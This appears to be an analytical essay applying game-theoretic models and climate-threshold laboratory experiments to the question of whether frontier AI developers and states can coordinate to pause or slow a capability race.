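The last column assumes that one racing rival does as much harm as five, and that the rivals decide independently. At L = 3, the probability that all five show restraint must be at least 0.71, so the developer must be about 93 per cent confident in each (the fifth root of 0.71 is about 0.93). If the rivals' choices are linked, for example because one law binds them all, the developer needs less confidence in each. If all five always act alike, 71 per cent is again enough.

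Katzke and Futerman also describe a critical level of trust, p*, which they say falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint (R) and mutual racing (P) widens. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, if the first number in each cell of their table belongs to the column player, and these give a p* of 0.11. But p* also depends on T, the payoff from racing alone. If T were 9 instead of 2, p* would be 0.5, even though the gap between R and P would be the same.

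In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing by either country imposes a cost c on both, and p* simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, a country needs to be 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back when c = 3, and 10 per cent confident when c = 18.

A very large catastrophe can therefore encourage restraint even when a second racer adds no risk. In that version of the two-developer example, p* is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.2L), which is 0.19 at L = 10 and only 0.002 at L = 1,000. At the larger loss, a developer should restrain itself if it thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that its rival will too.

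Verification helps by raising p, whereas a penalty for racing lowers T and P, which in turn lowers p*. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic penalty could change the payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake, so they put more hope in verification. They suggest that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That is true if p* is 0.11, but at L = 2.5 in the table, an inspection that leaves a developer 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back isn't quite enough.

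### Why the worse equilibrium can be likelier

Katzke and Futerman think two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational. But rationality isn't enough, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium between rational players. At L = 3, each developer needs to be 71 per cent sure that the other won't race before it holds back itself. If one developer suspects that its rival is only 60 per cent sure, it should expect the rival to race, and so it should race too, even if neither wants a race.

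Economists call a choice risk dominant if it is the better one for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to race or show restraint. Racing is risk dominant when p* is above 0.5, and restraint is when it is below. At L = 3, a developer that gives its rival even odds expects 0.10 from racing and 0.025 from restraint, so it races. If both developers reason this way, each gets −0.20, whereas each would get 0.50 if both showed restraint. Restraint becomes risk dominant once L exceeds 3.75.

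Experiments give some support to this idea. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, analysed the choices of 970 people in eight earlier stag hunt experiments. In the two versions of the game where cooperation was risk dominant, most players cooperated by the eighth round. In versions with a p* between 0.5 and 0.9, the share who cooperated ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Cooperation was more common when p* was lower, but some groups cooperated fully even when the selfish choice was risk dominant.

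Part of that variation seems to come from how often players expected to meet the same partner. Among games with a p* of 0.8, cooperation was higher when players expected to meet more often. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since the main developers deal with each other repeatedly. They can also talk to each other, which the players in these experiments could not do. But the players knew the exact payoffs, while AI developers disagree about theirs.

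### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The calculations so far treat the two developers as equals. Roussel and colleagues' model, published in May 2026, lets one state lead the other. It has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, combines such things as computing power, research progress and GDP.
- The winner's advantage, W, is again what a state loses if its rival wins safely, up to a maximum of 1.
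- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is again measured in units of a safe win, and both states suffer it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works like luck, because a higher σ makes the stronger state less certain to win.

Each state chooses whether to pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Between equals, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when σ = 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when σ = 0.2.

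Roussel and colleagues identify four possible results. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, the states are in an assurance game, so they may both race or both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The next table shows the values of C that produce each result when W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

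| Leader's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Subversion occurs only when the leader is well ahead, with at least a 79 per cent chance of winning at these settings. Suppose its chance is 90 per cent and C is 2. If both states pause, the leader's expected payoff is 0.90 and the laggard's is 0.10. If the laggard then races, its chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe (15 per cent of 33), but its expected payoff still rises to 0.18, while the leader's falls to 0.57.

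The leader still does better by staying paused. If it raced too, it would restore its 90 per cent chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe would rise from 5 to 15 per cent and its expected payoff would fall to 0.47. The risk deters the laggard less, because a safe world in which both states pause is worth only 0.10 to it.

In this situation, better verification doesn't bring about a mutual pause. The laggard races even if it is certain that the leader has paused, and the leader stays paused even if it knows that the laggard is racing. A mutual pause requires making racing less attractive to the laggard. If the leader promised to share enough of the benefits to lower W from 1 to 0.7, the laggard would pause once C passed 2.3 instead of 3.7.

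The same result can occur between equally strong states that disagree about the danger. At the settings in the table, a state that estimates C at 10 pauses whatever its rival does, while one that estimates it at 1 races. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same C and leave differences in belief to later work.

Their model also favors a pause by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk. A real moratorium might only postpone the danger, which would make mutual restraint less valuable. The model ends when the first state succeeds, so a laggard can't cause a catastrophe later with its own system. Roussel and colleagues mention this limitation and expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

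### How dangerous governments think AI is

States act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk, and a government may not accept the 15 per cent figure. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, two equal states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before each would match the other's pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and that year's statement on extinction risk by leading researchers and company heads. In polls from 2023, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 per cent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. President Biden then signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley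 Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and several countries set up AI safety institutes.

This evidence shows that concern about AI spread in 2023 and 2024, but not that any government considers a loss of control worse than losing to its rival, which is the comparison that matters in the model. Single polls can't establish a trend, and worried citizens don't necessarily change a government's strategy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Governments can set up safety institutes and sign declarations while their companies continue at full speed, so these steps reveal little about the value governments put on C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in which Roussel and colleagues summarise their paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

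## The threshold model and the effect of not knowing where the threshold lies

In most of the games so far, developers choose between racing and restraint, and each pair of choices has its own level of risk. In a threshold model, every player chooses how much effort to contribute, and all escape the catastrophe if their combined effort reaches a certain level. Economists have used such models to study neighbours petitioning for a traffic light, officers plotting a coup and, more recently, climate change.

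### When one contribution matters

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) classes AI safety as a public good. People receive a threshold public good only if total contributions reach a set level. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed a version in which each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. In one equilibrium, exactly the required number of people contribute, because everyone would lose the good if one of them stopped, and anyone else who contributed would gain nothing by it.

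A player is pivotal if their contribution decides whether the threshold is reached. If too few others contribute, the player's contribution is wasted, and if enough others do, it is redundant. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, derives the rule that a player should contribute when the probability of being pivotal is at least c/v, where c is the cost of contributing and v is the value of the good. If contributing costs 1 and the good is worth 4, the player needs at least a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal.

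Uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower each person's chance of being pivotal. If five people know that they need three contributions, three of them contribute in the better equilibrium. Now suppose the number needed is 3 with a probability of 50 per cent, and 2 or 4 with a probability of 25 per cent each. If the good is worth five times the cost, there is an equilibrium in which a fourth person also contributes, because a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal is more than one in five. If the good is worth only one and a half times the cost, nobody contributes, because no one can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being pivotal. McBride proves that, in general, more uncertainty raises contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them when it isn't.

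### A threshold that everyone knows

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) uses a model to examine whether fear of a climate tipping point could sustain a treaty without a world government to enforce it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) simplifies the model into a game that people could play in a laboratory.

Each of N players can supply cheap and costly units of effort, with a limit on each. When the model is applied to climate change, the cheap units are ordinary emissions cuts and the costly ones remove carbon dioxide from the air. Every unit gives every player a small benefit b because it slows gradual warming. If total effort falls short of the threshold, every player loses X.

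In the laboratory version, each of the ten players has ten cheap units, which cost €0.10 each, and ten costly units, which cost €1 each. The benefit b is €0.05, the loss X is €15, and the threshold is 150 units. There are only 100 cheap units in total, so the players can't reach the threshold without costly ones.

Suppose each player supplies 15 units, 10 cheap and 5 costly. Each spends €6 and receives €7.50 (150 × €0.05), for a gain of €1.50. If one player supplied nothing while the others still supplied 15, that player would save the €6 but receive only €6.75 and then lose €15, for a net loss of €8.25. Withholding even one costly unit would save a player €0.95 but lose them €15. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, because every player's contribution is needed to avoid the €15 loss.

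If nobody contributes anything, each player loses €15. One player can't prevent this alone, because contributing all 20 of their units would cost €11, return €1 and leave the group 130 units short of the threshold. Zero effort is therefore also an equilibrium, and the players are in an assurance game, like the two developers in the case where a catastrophe was four times as bad as winning was good.

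Barrett argues that a treaty can easily select the better equilibrium, because the threat of catastrophe deters countries from withdrawing. If one country withdraws, the others can cut their own effort to the point where that country would rather make up the whole shortfall than let the catastrophe happen, so it ends up doing more than it would have done inside the treaty.

A known threshold doesn't help if the loss X is too small. With the numbers above, the group gains from reaching the threshold once X is at least €2.50, but full cooperation is an equilibrium only once X is at least €5.25. At a loss of €4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. The benefit b creates this gap, because a player who stops contributing still benefits from everyone else's units.

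### A threshold somewhere in a range

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, treat the threshold as equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w. The players can be sure they are safe only if their total effort reaches the top of the range.

Suppose they have agreed to do that, and one player considers holding back the last costly unit:

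1. Holding it back saves c, the cost of a costly unit, and gives up b, so the player gains c − b.
2. Total effort is now one unit below the top of the range. The chance that the threshold lies in that last unit is 1/w.
3. The player's expected loss therefore rises by X/w.

The player supplies the unit if X/w is at least c − b. Full cooperation is thus an equilibrium only if

w ≤ X / (c − b)

The right-hand side is the range width above which the player holds back the last unit. With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, it is 15/0.95, or about 15.8. If the range is 10 wide, from 145 to 155, holding back the last unit saves €0.95 and adds an expected loss of €1.50, so the player supplies it. If the range is 20 wide, from 140 to 160, the saving is the same but the added expected loss is only €0.75, so the player holds the unit back.

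| Width of range | Total effort for certain safety | Expected loss from holding back one unit | Smallest X that sustains full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 155 | €1.50 | €9.50 |
| 20 | 160 | €0.75 | €19 |
| 30 | 165 | €0.50 | €28.50 |
| 100 | 200 | €0.15 | €95 |

The condition is again McBride's rule. The player compares the chance that a unit is pivotal, 1/w, with the unit's net cost divided by the loss it might prevent. When the chance is greater than that ratio, some uncertainty raises total effort, from 150 units to 155.

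Beyond the dividing line, zero effort is the only equilibrium. At a width of 20, a player who expects the others to supply 16 units each does best by supplying only the cheap units and holding back all six costly ones. If all ten players do this, they supply 100 units between them, which is below the bottom of the range, so the cheap units do nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Each cheap unit costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to the player who supplies it, so the players drop those too. Yet every player would be €16 better off if all of them supplied 16 units. Leaving out the last of those units would save the group €0.50 and add €7.50 to its expected losses, but each player counts only a tenth of those losses. Laboratory groups still supplied some units, but their success at avoiding the catastrophe changed sharply at the dividing line.

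Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If X could be anything from €10 to €20, players who care only about their average result behave as if it were €15. Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as an example of a known threshold with an unknown impact. People knew when computers might fail but not how bad the failures would be.

In Barrett's own model, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In one example, 20 countries face a known threshold of 600 units. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if it would cost each country at least 50, and countries will keep to their shares of the effort if it would cost each at least 421. If the threshold may instead be anywhere from 550 to 650, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once each country's loss is at least 78. But each country's last unit of effort now costs it 32.5, gives it a direct benefit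 of 1 and cuts the risk by one percentage point, so countries will keep to their shares only if the loss is at least 3,150. Barrett's table gives 9,923 for this minimum, which is more than his assumptions require. With either number, uncertainty hardly changes what the countries want as a group but makes it much harder for them to achieve.

Assuming a range with a sharp upper edge also makes cooperation look easier. Under a bell-shaped distribution, the chance that one more unit prevents the catastrophe falls gradually as effort rises, so the players have no obvious stopping point to agree on. Barrett expects most uncertain thresholds to leave countries in a prisoner's dilemma. He jokingly suggests a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe at a published concentration of greenhouse gases, but his serious proposal is agreements that don't depend on the natural threshold. The Montreal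 Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made joining worthwhile as long as others joined.

### Larger losses and larger gains from speed

Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium again if the loss, X, is large enough. When the threshold range is 100 units wide, X has to be at least €95, more than six times its value in the laboratory. Zero effort also remains an equilibrium, however large X is. The range starts at 100 units and one player can supply at most 20, so a player who expects the other nine to supply fewer than 80 in total can't affect the risk. A larger loss gives that player no reason to contribute, as in the earlier case where a second racer added no risk.

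Barrett assumes that losses are limited. The economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes, which might seem to contradict Barrett's, assumes they have no limit and shows that the expected gain from cutting emissions can then be infinite. Barrett points out that under this assumption each country would do everything it could, even if no other country joined in. The result requires every unit of effort to lower the risk at least slightly, and people to put no limit on what they would give up for a small improvement in their chances.

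A larger private gain from speed makes cooperation harder. Suppose that holding back a unit of effort saves its €1 cost and also moves €1 of expected prize from the other players to the one who held it back. The dividing line falls from 15.8 to 15/1.95, or about 7.7, so even a range of 10 rules out full cooperation. At a width of 100, X would have to be €195 instead of €95. Full effort is still as valuable to the group, because the prize money only moves between players.

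### From climate to frontier AI

Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell participants that the experiment was about climate, and they extend their results to space debris, antibiotic resistance and fishing. They don't mention AI, so the application to AI below is an inference from their model.

| Part of the model | Climate | Possible counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of effort | A cut in emissions | A month's delay, or computing power moved from capability research to safety |
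| Cheap unit | Ordinary emission cuts | Testing and security that a developer almost wants for its own sake |
| Costly unit (c) | Removing carbon dioxide from the air | Holding back a system while rivals advance |
| Benefit of each unit (b) | Less gradual warming | Fewer everyday accidents, and safety research that others can use |
| Loss (X) | Crossing a tipping point | A shared catastrophe |

For example, suppose one unit is a month's delay by one developer, there are five developers, and each considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as the net loss from a month's delay. The dividing line is then 100 developer-months, or 20 months of joint delay. If the developers know that safety requires between 12 and 24 months of joint delay, the range is 60 developer-months wide and a joint delay of 24 months is an equilibrium. If the required delay could be anything from one year to five, the range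 is 240 developer-months wide and full cooperation breaks down, even though the developers may all agree that some delay is necessary.

What the threshold itself would be is less clear, and it could be one of three things. (Roussel and colleagues use the word differently again, for the perceived cost of catastrophe at which a state changes its choice.)

The threshold may be a level of capability above which an AI system might be able to escape control or help almost anyone build a weapon. The danger then depends on the most advanced system, not on the sum of the developers' efforts. The dividing line still applies if all developers have stopped at a level they know to be safe. A developer that takes one more step gains a little and adds X/w to its expected loss, where w is now the width of the range of capability in which the danger might begin. But once one developer has gone further, the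 others can follow it to the same level without adding to the risk.

The risk of catastrophe may instead accumulate over time, without any threshold. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet, and a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 per cent over a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. If risk works like this, a developer's restraint always reduces it somewhat but never determines alone whether catastrophe happens. The problem is then more like gradual warming than a tipping point. Governments could set a limit on total risk, but they would have to choose the level and enforce it themselves.

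The catastrophic threshold may depend on safety knowledge, so that a given level of capability is dangerous until researchers understand it well enough and safe afterwards. The threshold then moves as safety research advances, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Developers can stay on the safe side of it by slowing capabilities or by learning about safety faster. This version of the threshold is closest to what supporters of pacing have in mind. Delay then helps by giving researchers time to learn about safety, so a month in which nobody does contributes very little.

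### Where the analogy strains

The greatest difference is that climate models have no prize for finishing first. A country that cuts its emissions by less than its share saves money but doesn't come to dominate the others, whereas a developer that holds back less than its share may win the prize. Because a small step is worth most when rivals are close, adding this gain to c, as in the €1 example, is only a rough correction. In the winner-take-all race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a shared catastrophe drops out of the equilibrium condition.

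A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), also emphasises the prize. It argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into stag hunts as the damage mounts, whereas a lead in AI isn't depleted by use and a rival's safety failures are hard to see. The prize doesn't have to be real, as long as decision-makers believe in it. The post is too hopeful about climate, which Barrett and Dannenberg consider a prisoner's dilemma because nobody knows where the tipping point is. It is also too quick to treat AI competition as a single-round game, since developers release new models several times a year and can respond to each other.

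Safety efforts also differ from emission cuts in that they often can't replace one another. AI Impacts (2016) took a classification of global public goods from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* and applied it to superintelligence built by governments. In this classification, climate protection depends on everyone's total effort, asteroid defence on the single best effort, and eradicating a disease on the weakest effort. AI Impacts considers the technical problem of controlling superintelligence a matter of single best effort, because one country could solve it for all. It classes keeping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint, which works only if countries refrain. Slowing a race is closer to mutual restraint than to total effort, because if one of five developers races past the danger point, the other four can't make up for it by slowing down twice as much.

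The ten players in the laboratory game are identical, whereas *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* stresses that a few leading developers and states have far more leverage than the rest. This inequality could make cooperation easier. Zero effort is always an equilibrium in the climate game because no player can reach even the lowest possible threshold alone. But if one developer were far enough ahead to account for most of the danger, its own restraint might lower the risk, giving it a reason to slow down without waiting for others.

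Being able to choose more than once may also help players avoid a threshold they can't locate. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, objects that Barrett's players choose only once. He imagines several users of a reservoir that salt water will ruin if they draw it down too far. They don't know how far is too far, but they know their present use has done no harm. If they value that level of use enough, staying there is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, developers could agree to stop at the capabilities they already have without first settling where the danger begins. But past experience is a weaker guide with AI than with a reservoir, because people keep finding new uses for a released model and some of its dangers may take time to appear. Each developer must also value the present level more than a gamble on the next one, and the prize makes that gamble more attractive.

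The dividing line also assumes that players know the range and consider every value in it equally likely. AI developers don't have that knowledge, and Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that threshold uncertainty was especially harmful when players didn't know the probabilities either. Developers may also disagree about the range. A developer that is sure the danger begins far above present capabilities sees no risk in the next step and will take it, no matter how bad it believes the catastrophe would be.

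## Laboratory experiments on shared thresholds

According to the threshold model, players who know how much effort they need can avoid a catastrophe together, but players with only a rough idea will fail. Researchers have tested this by giving people money and a shared target. Most of their games are about climate change and some have no story, but the players resemble AI developers in that each gives something up by holding back, and all lose if too few hold back. In *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies of this kind, 67 of which used a threshold.

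### Six players and a €120 target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard game. Thirty groups of six students played it, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. The players kept their remaining money if the account reached €120; otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

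| Risk of loss | Average take-home if nobody pays | Take-home if everybody pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The two middle columns explain most of the result. At a 10 per cent risk, a group does better by paying nothing, so it is sensible to miss the target. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying are worth the same on average. The players have a strong common interest in reaching the target only at 90 per cent, and even then half the groups narrowly missed it, as can happen in any assurance game.

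Later groups did better with the same incentives. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeats the 90 per cent version and adds groups with unequal wealth. In *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) report that all of these groups succeeded, and suspect that the players tried harder because their money paid for a particular reforestation programme. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, repeated the game in Nottingham with pounds instead of euros, and most of their groups reached the target. The share of groups that succeeded with the same payoffs has therefore ranged from half to all, so these percentages are a poor forecast of how often AI developers would succeed.

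### Smaller disasters along the way

Milinski and Innocenti mainly tested whether smaller losses along the way make people more careful. Of their 90 groups, 30 played the ordinary game. The other 60 also had to be on schedule in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 to reach the final target. In half of these groups, each missed deadline cost every player £1. In the other half, the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

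Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, because the same money counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of the 30 groups with the small penalty met all four deadlines, and only 12 of the 30 with the rising penalty did. Contributions tended to increase before a deadline and fall after it. All three kinds of group reached the final target about equally often. Four groups with the rising penalty lost at least £24 per player before missing the final target.

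Milinski and Innocenti blame failures to reach the £120 target on players who paid less than their £20 share and left others to make up the difference. About 35 per cent of the 540 students did so, and their choices in the first round predicted how they would play later. Groups with more of these players failed more often, but this is partly true by definition, since a group can miss the target only if somebody pays less than £20.

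The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a serious but survivable AI accident would make developers hold back. However, the players knew from the start exactly how likely the final catastrophe was, and they learned nothing new about it from the smaller losses. After a real accident, a developer could conclude that the danger is greater than it had thought.

### Pledges, inequality and group size

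Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, set the risk of loss at 50 per cent and changed the game so that a computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In 20 groups it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the other 20 it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, who therefore began free play €12 richer. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also make non-binding pledges after rounds 3 and 7, announcing how much they intended to contribute.

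| Players | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to lower a group's chance of success and pledges seem to raise it, but 40 groups are too few to be sure of either effect. Altogether, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

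Inequality could be a problem because equal payments in the remaining rounds gave the poor players no expected gain. If everyone paid €2 in each of those rounds, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. If everyone stopped paying, their expected payoffs would be €20 and €14. The rich players therefore had to pay more to make success worthwhile for everybody.

In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players had each paid about €20 by the end. In the groups that failed, the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. In round 4, the first in which players could choose for themselves, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive, although the generous players may have been in groups that would have succeeded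 anyway. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62 per cent of the rich players did.

In this game the rich are the players who showed the least restraint in the early rounds. They resemble an AI leader that got ahead by racing, and a laggard may see little point in restraint unless the leader gives up more. Mokos and colleagues report that researchers found no harm from unequal wealth alone in several later climate games, although the poorer players paid more than their share. Success fell, however, when the poorer players also had more to lose from a catastrophe.

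Even very simple communication can help. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had 351 students in Kunming, China, play in groups of 3, 7 or 11. The target was proportional to group size, and the risk of loss was again 50 per cent. In about half of the groups, players could tell the others how hopeful and satisfied they were by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds.

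| Group size | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Most groups of 7 and 11 were behind schedule after five rounds. Among groups that couldn't communicate, those that eventually failed seemed to give up at this point, and their deficits grew. When players could communicate, they kept paying, and even the groups that failed came close to the target. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries, and got nearly the same results. The effect of group size is encouraging for frontier AI, which has few leading developers, but it would be less encouraging if many more companies came close to developing the dangerous capabilities.

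### When players don't know the threshold

In all these games, the players knew the threshold. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg withheld it from some groups in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They used the ten-player game described earlier, in which each player can supply ten cheap units of effort and ten costly ones. Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 units and that missing it would cost each player €15. Ten knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Another ten knew the loss but only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 units. The last ten knew only the two ranges. After the players had made their choices, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to determine any unknown values.

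Everyone chose only once. Before that, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, and neither was binding.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Mean pledge per player | Mean total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 150.9 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 155.5 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 77.2 |
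| Neither | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions, as the model predicts, but uncertainty about the threshold cut them to about half. Only 4 of the 20 groups in the last two rows contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. Their risk was still at least 80 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

Players who knew the threshold were also more likely to keep their pledges. Among them, 98 per cent supplied at least as much as they had pledged, while 82 per cent of those who knew only the loss supplied less. The average group in the second condition pledged a total of 158 units, which would have given it a 58 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but nine of the ten groups supplied too little to have any chance.

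Their proposals were also too low. Only 29 per cent of players proposed a total of 200, the only one that guaranteed safety, though it would have left each player €14 better off than if nobody had supplied anything. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had made proposals to motivate the others and thought a lower figure would be more credible. If AI developers are equally unsure where the danger begins, their public commitments may reflect what they want rivals to do more than what they plan to do themselves.

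The model did less well at predicting how much players would supply. It predicts that they will supply nothing when the threshold is this uncertain, but most supplied something. The most common choice, made by 36 per cent, was to supply ten units, all of the cheap ones and none of the costly ones. The equivalent for a developer would be to pay for testing and security but keep racing.

The two groups that failed despite knowing both the threshold and the loss each had one player who contributed far less than he or she had pledged. The other nine couldn't make up the difference because everyone had to choose at the same time. A group that aims for exactly the required total has no margin for even one defector. Developers who can watch each other over months could respond to a defection if they notice it in time.

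### Testing the dividing line

A range of 100 to 200 is a severe test, because players can be certain of safety only if everyone contributes everything they can. In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg also reported results for narrower ranges, with the same payoffs and the same average threshold of 150. With these payoffs, full cooperation should be possible if the range is less than about 15.8 units wide, but not if it is wider. The experiment involved 500 students, with ten groups of ten for each range.

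| Threshold | Groups that made certain of safety | Players who supplied at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold range was 145 to 155, the six groups that didn't guarantee safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided the catastrophe. The wider range raised the total needed to guarantee safety from 155 units to 160, or only €0.50 more per player, so the cost of safety can't explain the difference. The wider range mainly changed how much a single unit reduced the risk.

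The share of players who honoured their pledges fell from 80 to 55 per cent across the dividing line, a less abrupt change than in the results. When safety depends on nearly everyone, a moderate loss of trust is enough to cause complete failure.

In the experiment, cooperation broke down somewhere between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that this breaking point shifts with the loss and the cost of effort, but the experiment didn't test this because it held both constant. The untested prediction matters more for AI, because developers are unlikely to face the same ratio as in the experiment, where the loss was 15 times the cost of one unit of restraint.

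The results for the known threshold and the widest range also match those from 2012 in every detail, including one group that cut its risk by 7 percentage points. Both sets of results apparently come from the same 20 groups, so the second paper adds 30 new groups rather than 50.

### Is an uncertain threshold better than none?

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examined whether warning people about an uncertain threshold is useful if the uncertainty leads to failure. It added groups that faced no catastrophe. Each unit contributed still gave every player €0.05, just as a small reduction in gradual warming would benefit everyone. Selfish players should contribute nothing in either this version or the one with a threshold somewhere from 100 to 200.

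Groups without a threshold supplied 49 units on average, against 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. The last two figures are again from 2012. Fear of a catastrophe at an unknown point therefore raised the average supply by more than half. A quarter of the players who faced the uncertain threshold bought some of the costly units, which made no sense for them individually.

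In this game the extra effort almost never reduced the risk, because no amount below 100 units could. Partial restraint would help more in AI if every month of racing adds to the danger and there is no threshold.

### Unknown odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues later used the game to test what happens when players don't know the odds either. Groups of six played ten rounds, with €40 for each player. A group that missed its threshold always lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Players could propose a group total before rounds 1 and 6.

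Of the 50 groups, ten knew that the threshold was €120. For the rest, it could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. Ten groups knew that all these values were equally likely, and ten knew that values near €120 were more likely than the others. For the remaining 20, nobody knew the odds, including the experimenters. In ten of these groups, the odds had been set by another student, who distributed 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing the purpose.

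All ten groups with a known threshold reached €120, as did 4 of the 20 groups that knew the odds and 1 of the 20 that didn't. Groups with unknown odds paid less and differed more from each other. In the version with the blank grid, the lowest-paying group contributed €26 in total, including €6 in the opening round, and the highest-paying group contributed €118, including €14 in the opening round. Groups that knew the threshold could recover from a slow start, but where the odds were unknown, a low opening round usually led to low payments throughout. This suggests that when developers can't determine from the science what to do, the example set by the first few may strongly influence the rest.

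However, counting how many groups reached €120 understates how well the groups facing an uncertain threshold did. If every threshold up to €240 is equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by paying only €100, because the extra safety from paying more is worth less than it costs. Groups in this condition paid about €101 on average, which is close to the best they could do. Their lower success rate reflects a harder problem as much as a failure to cooperate.

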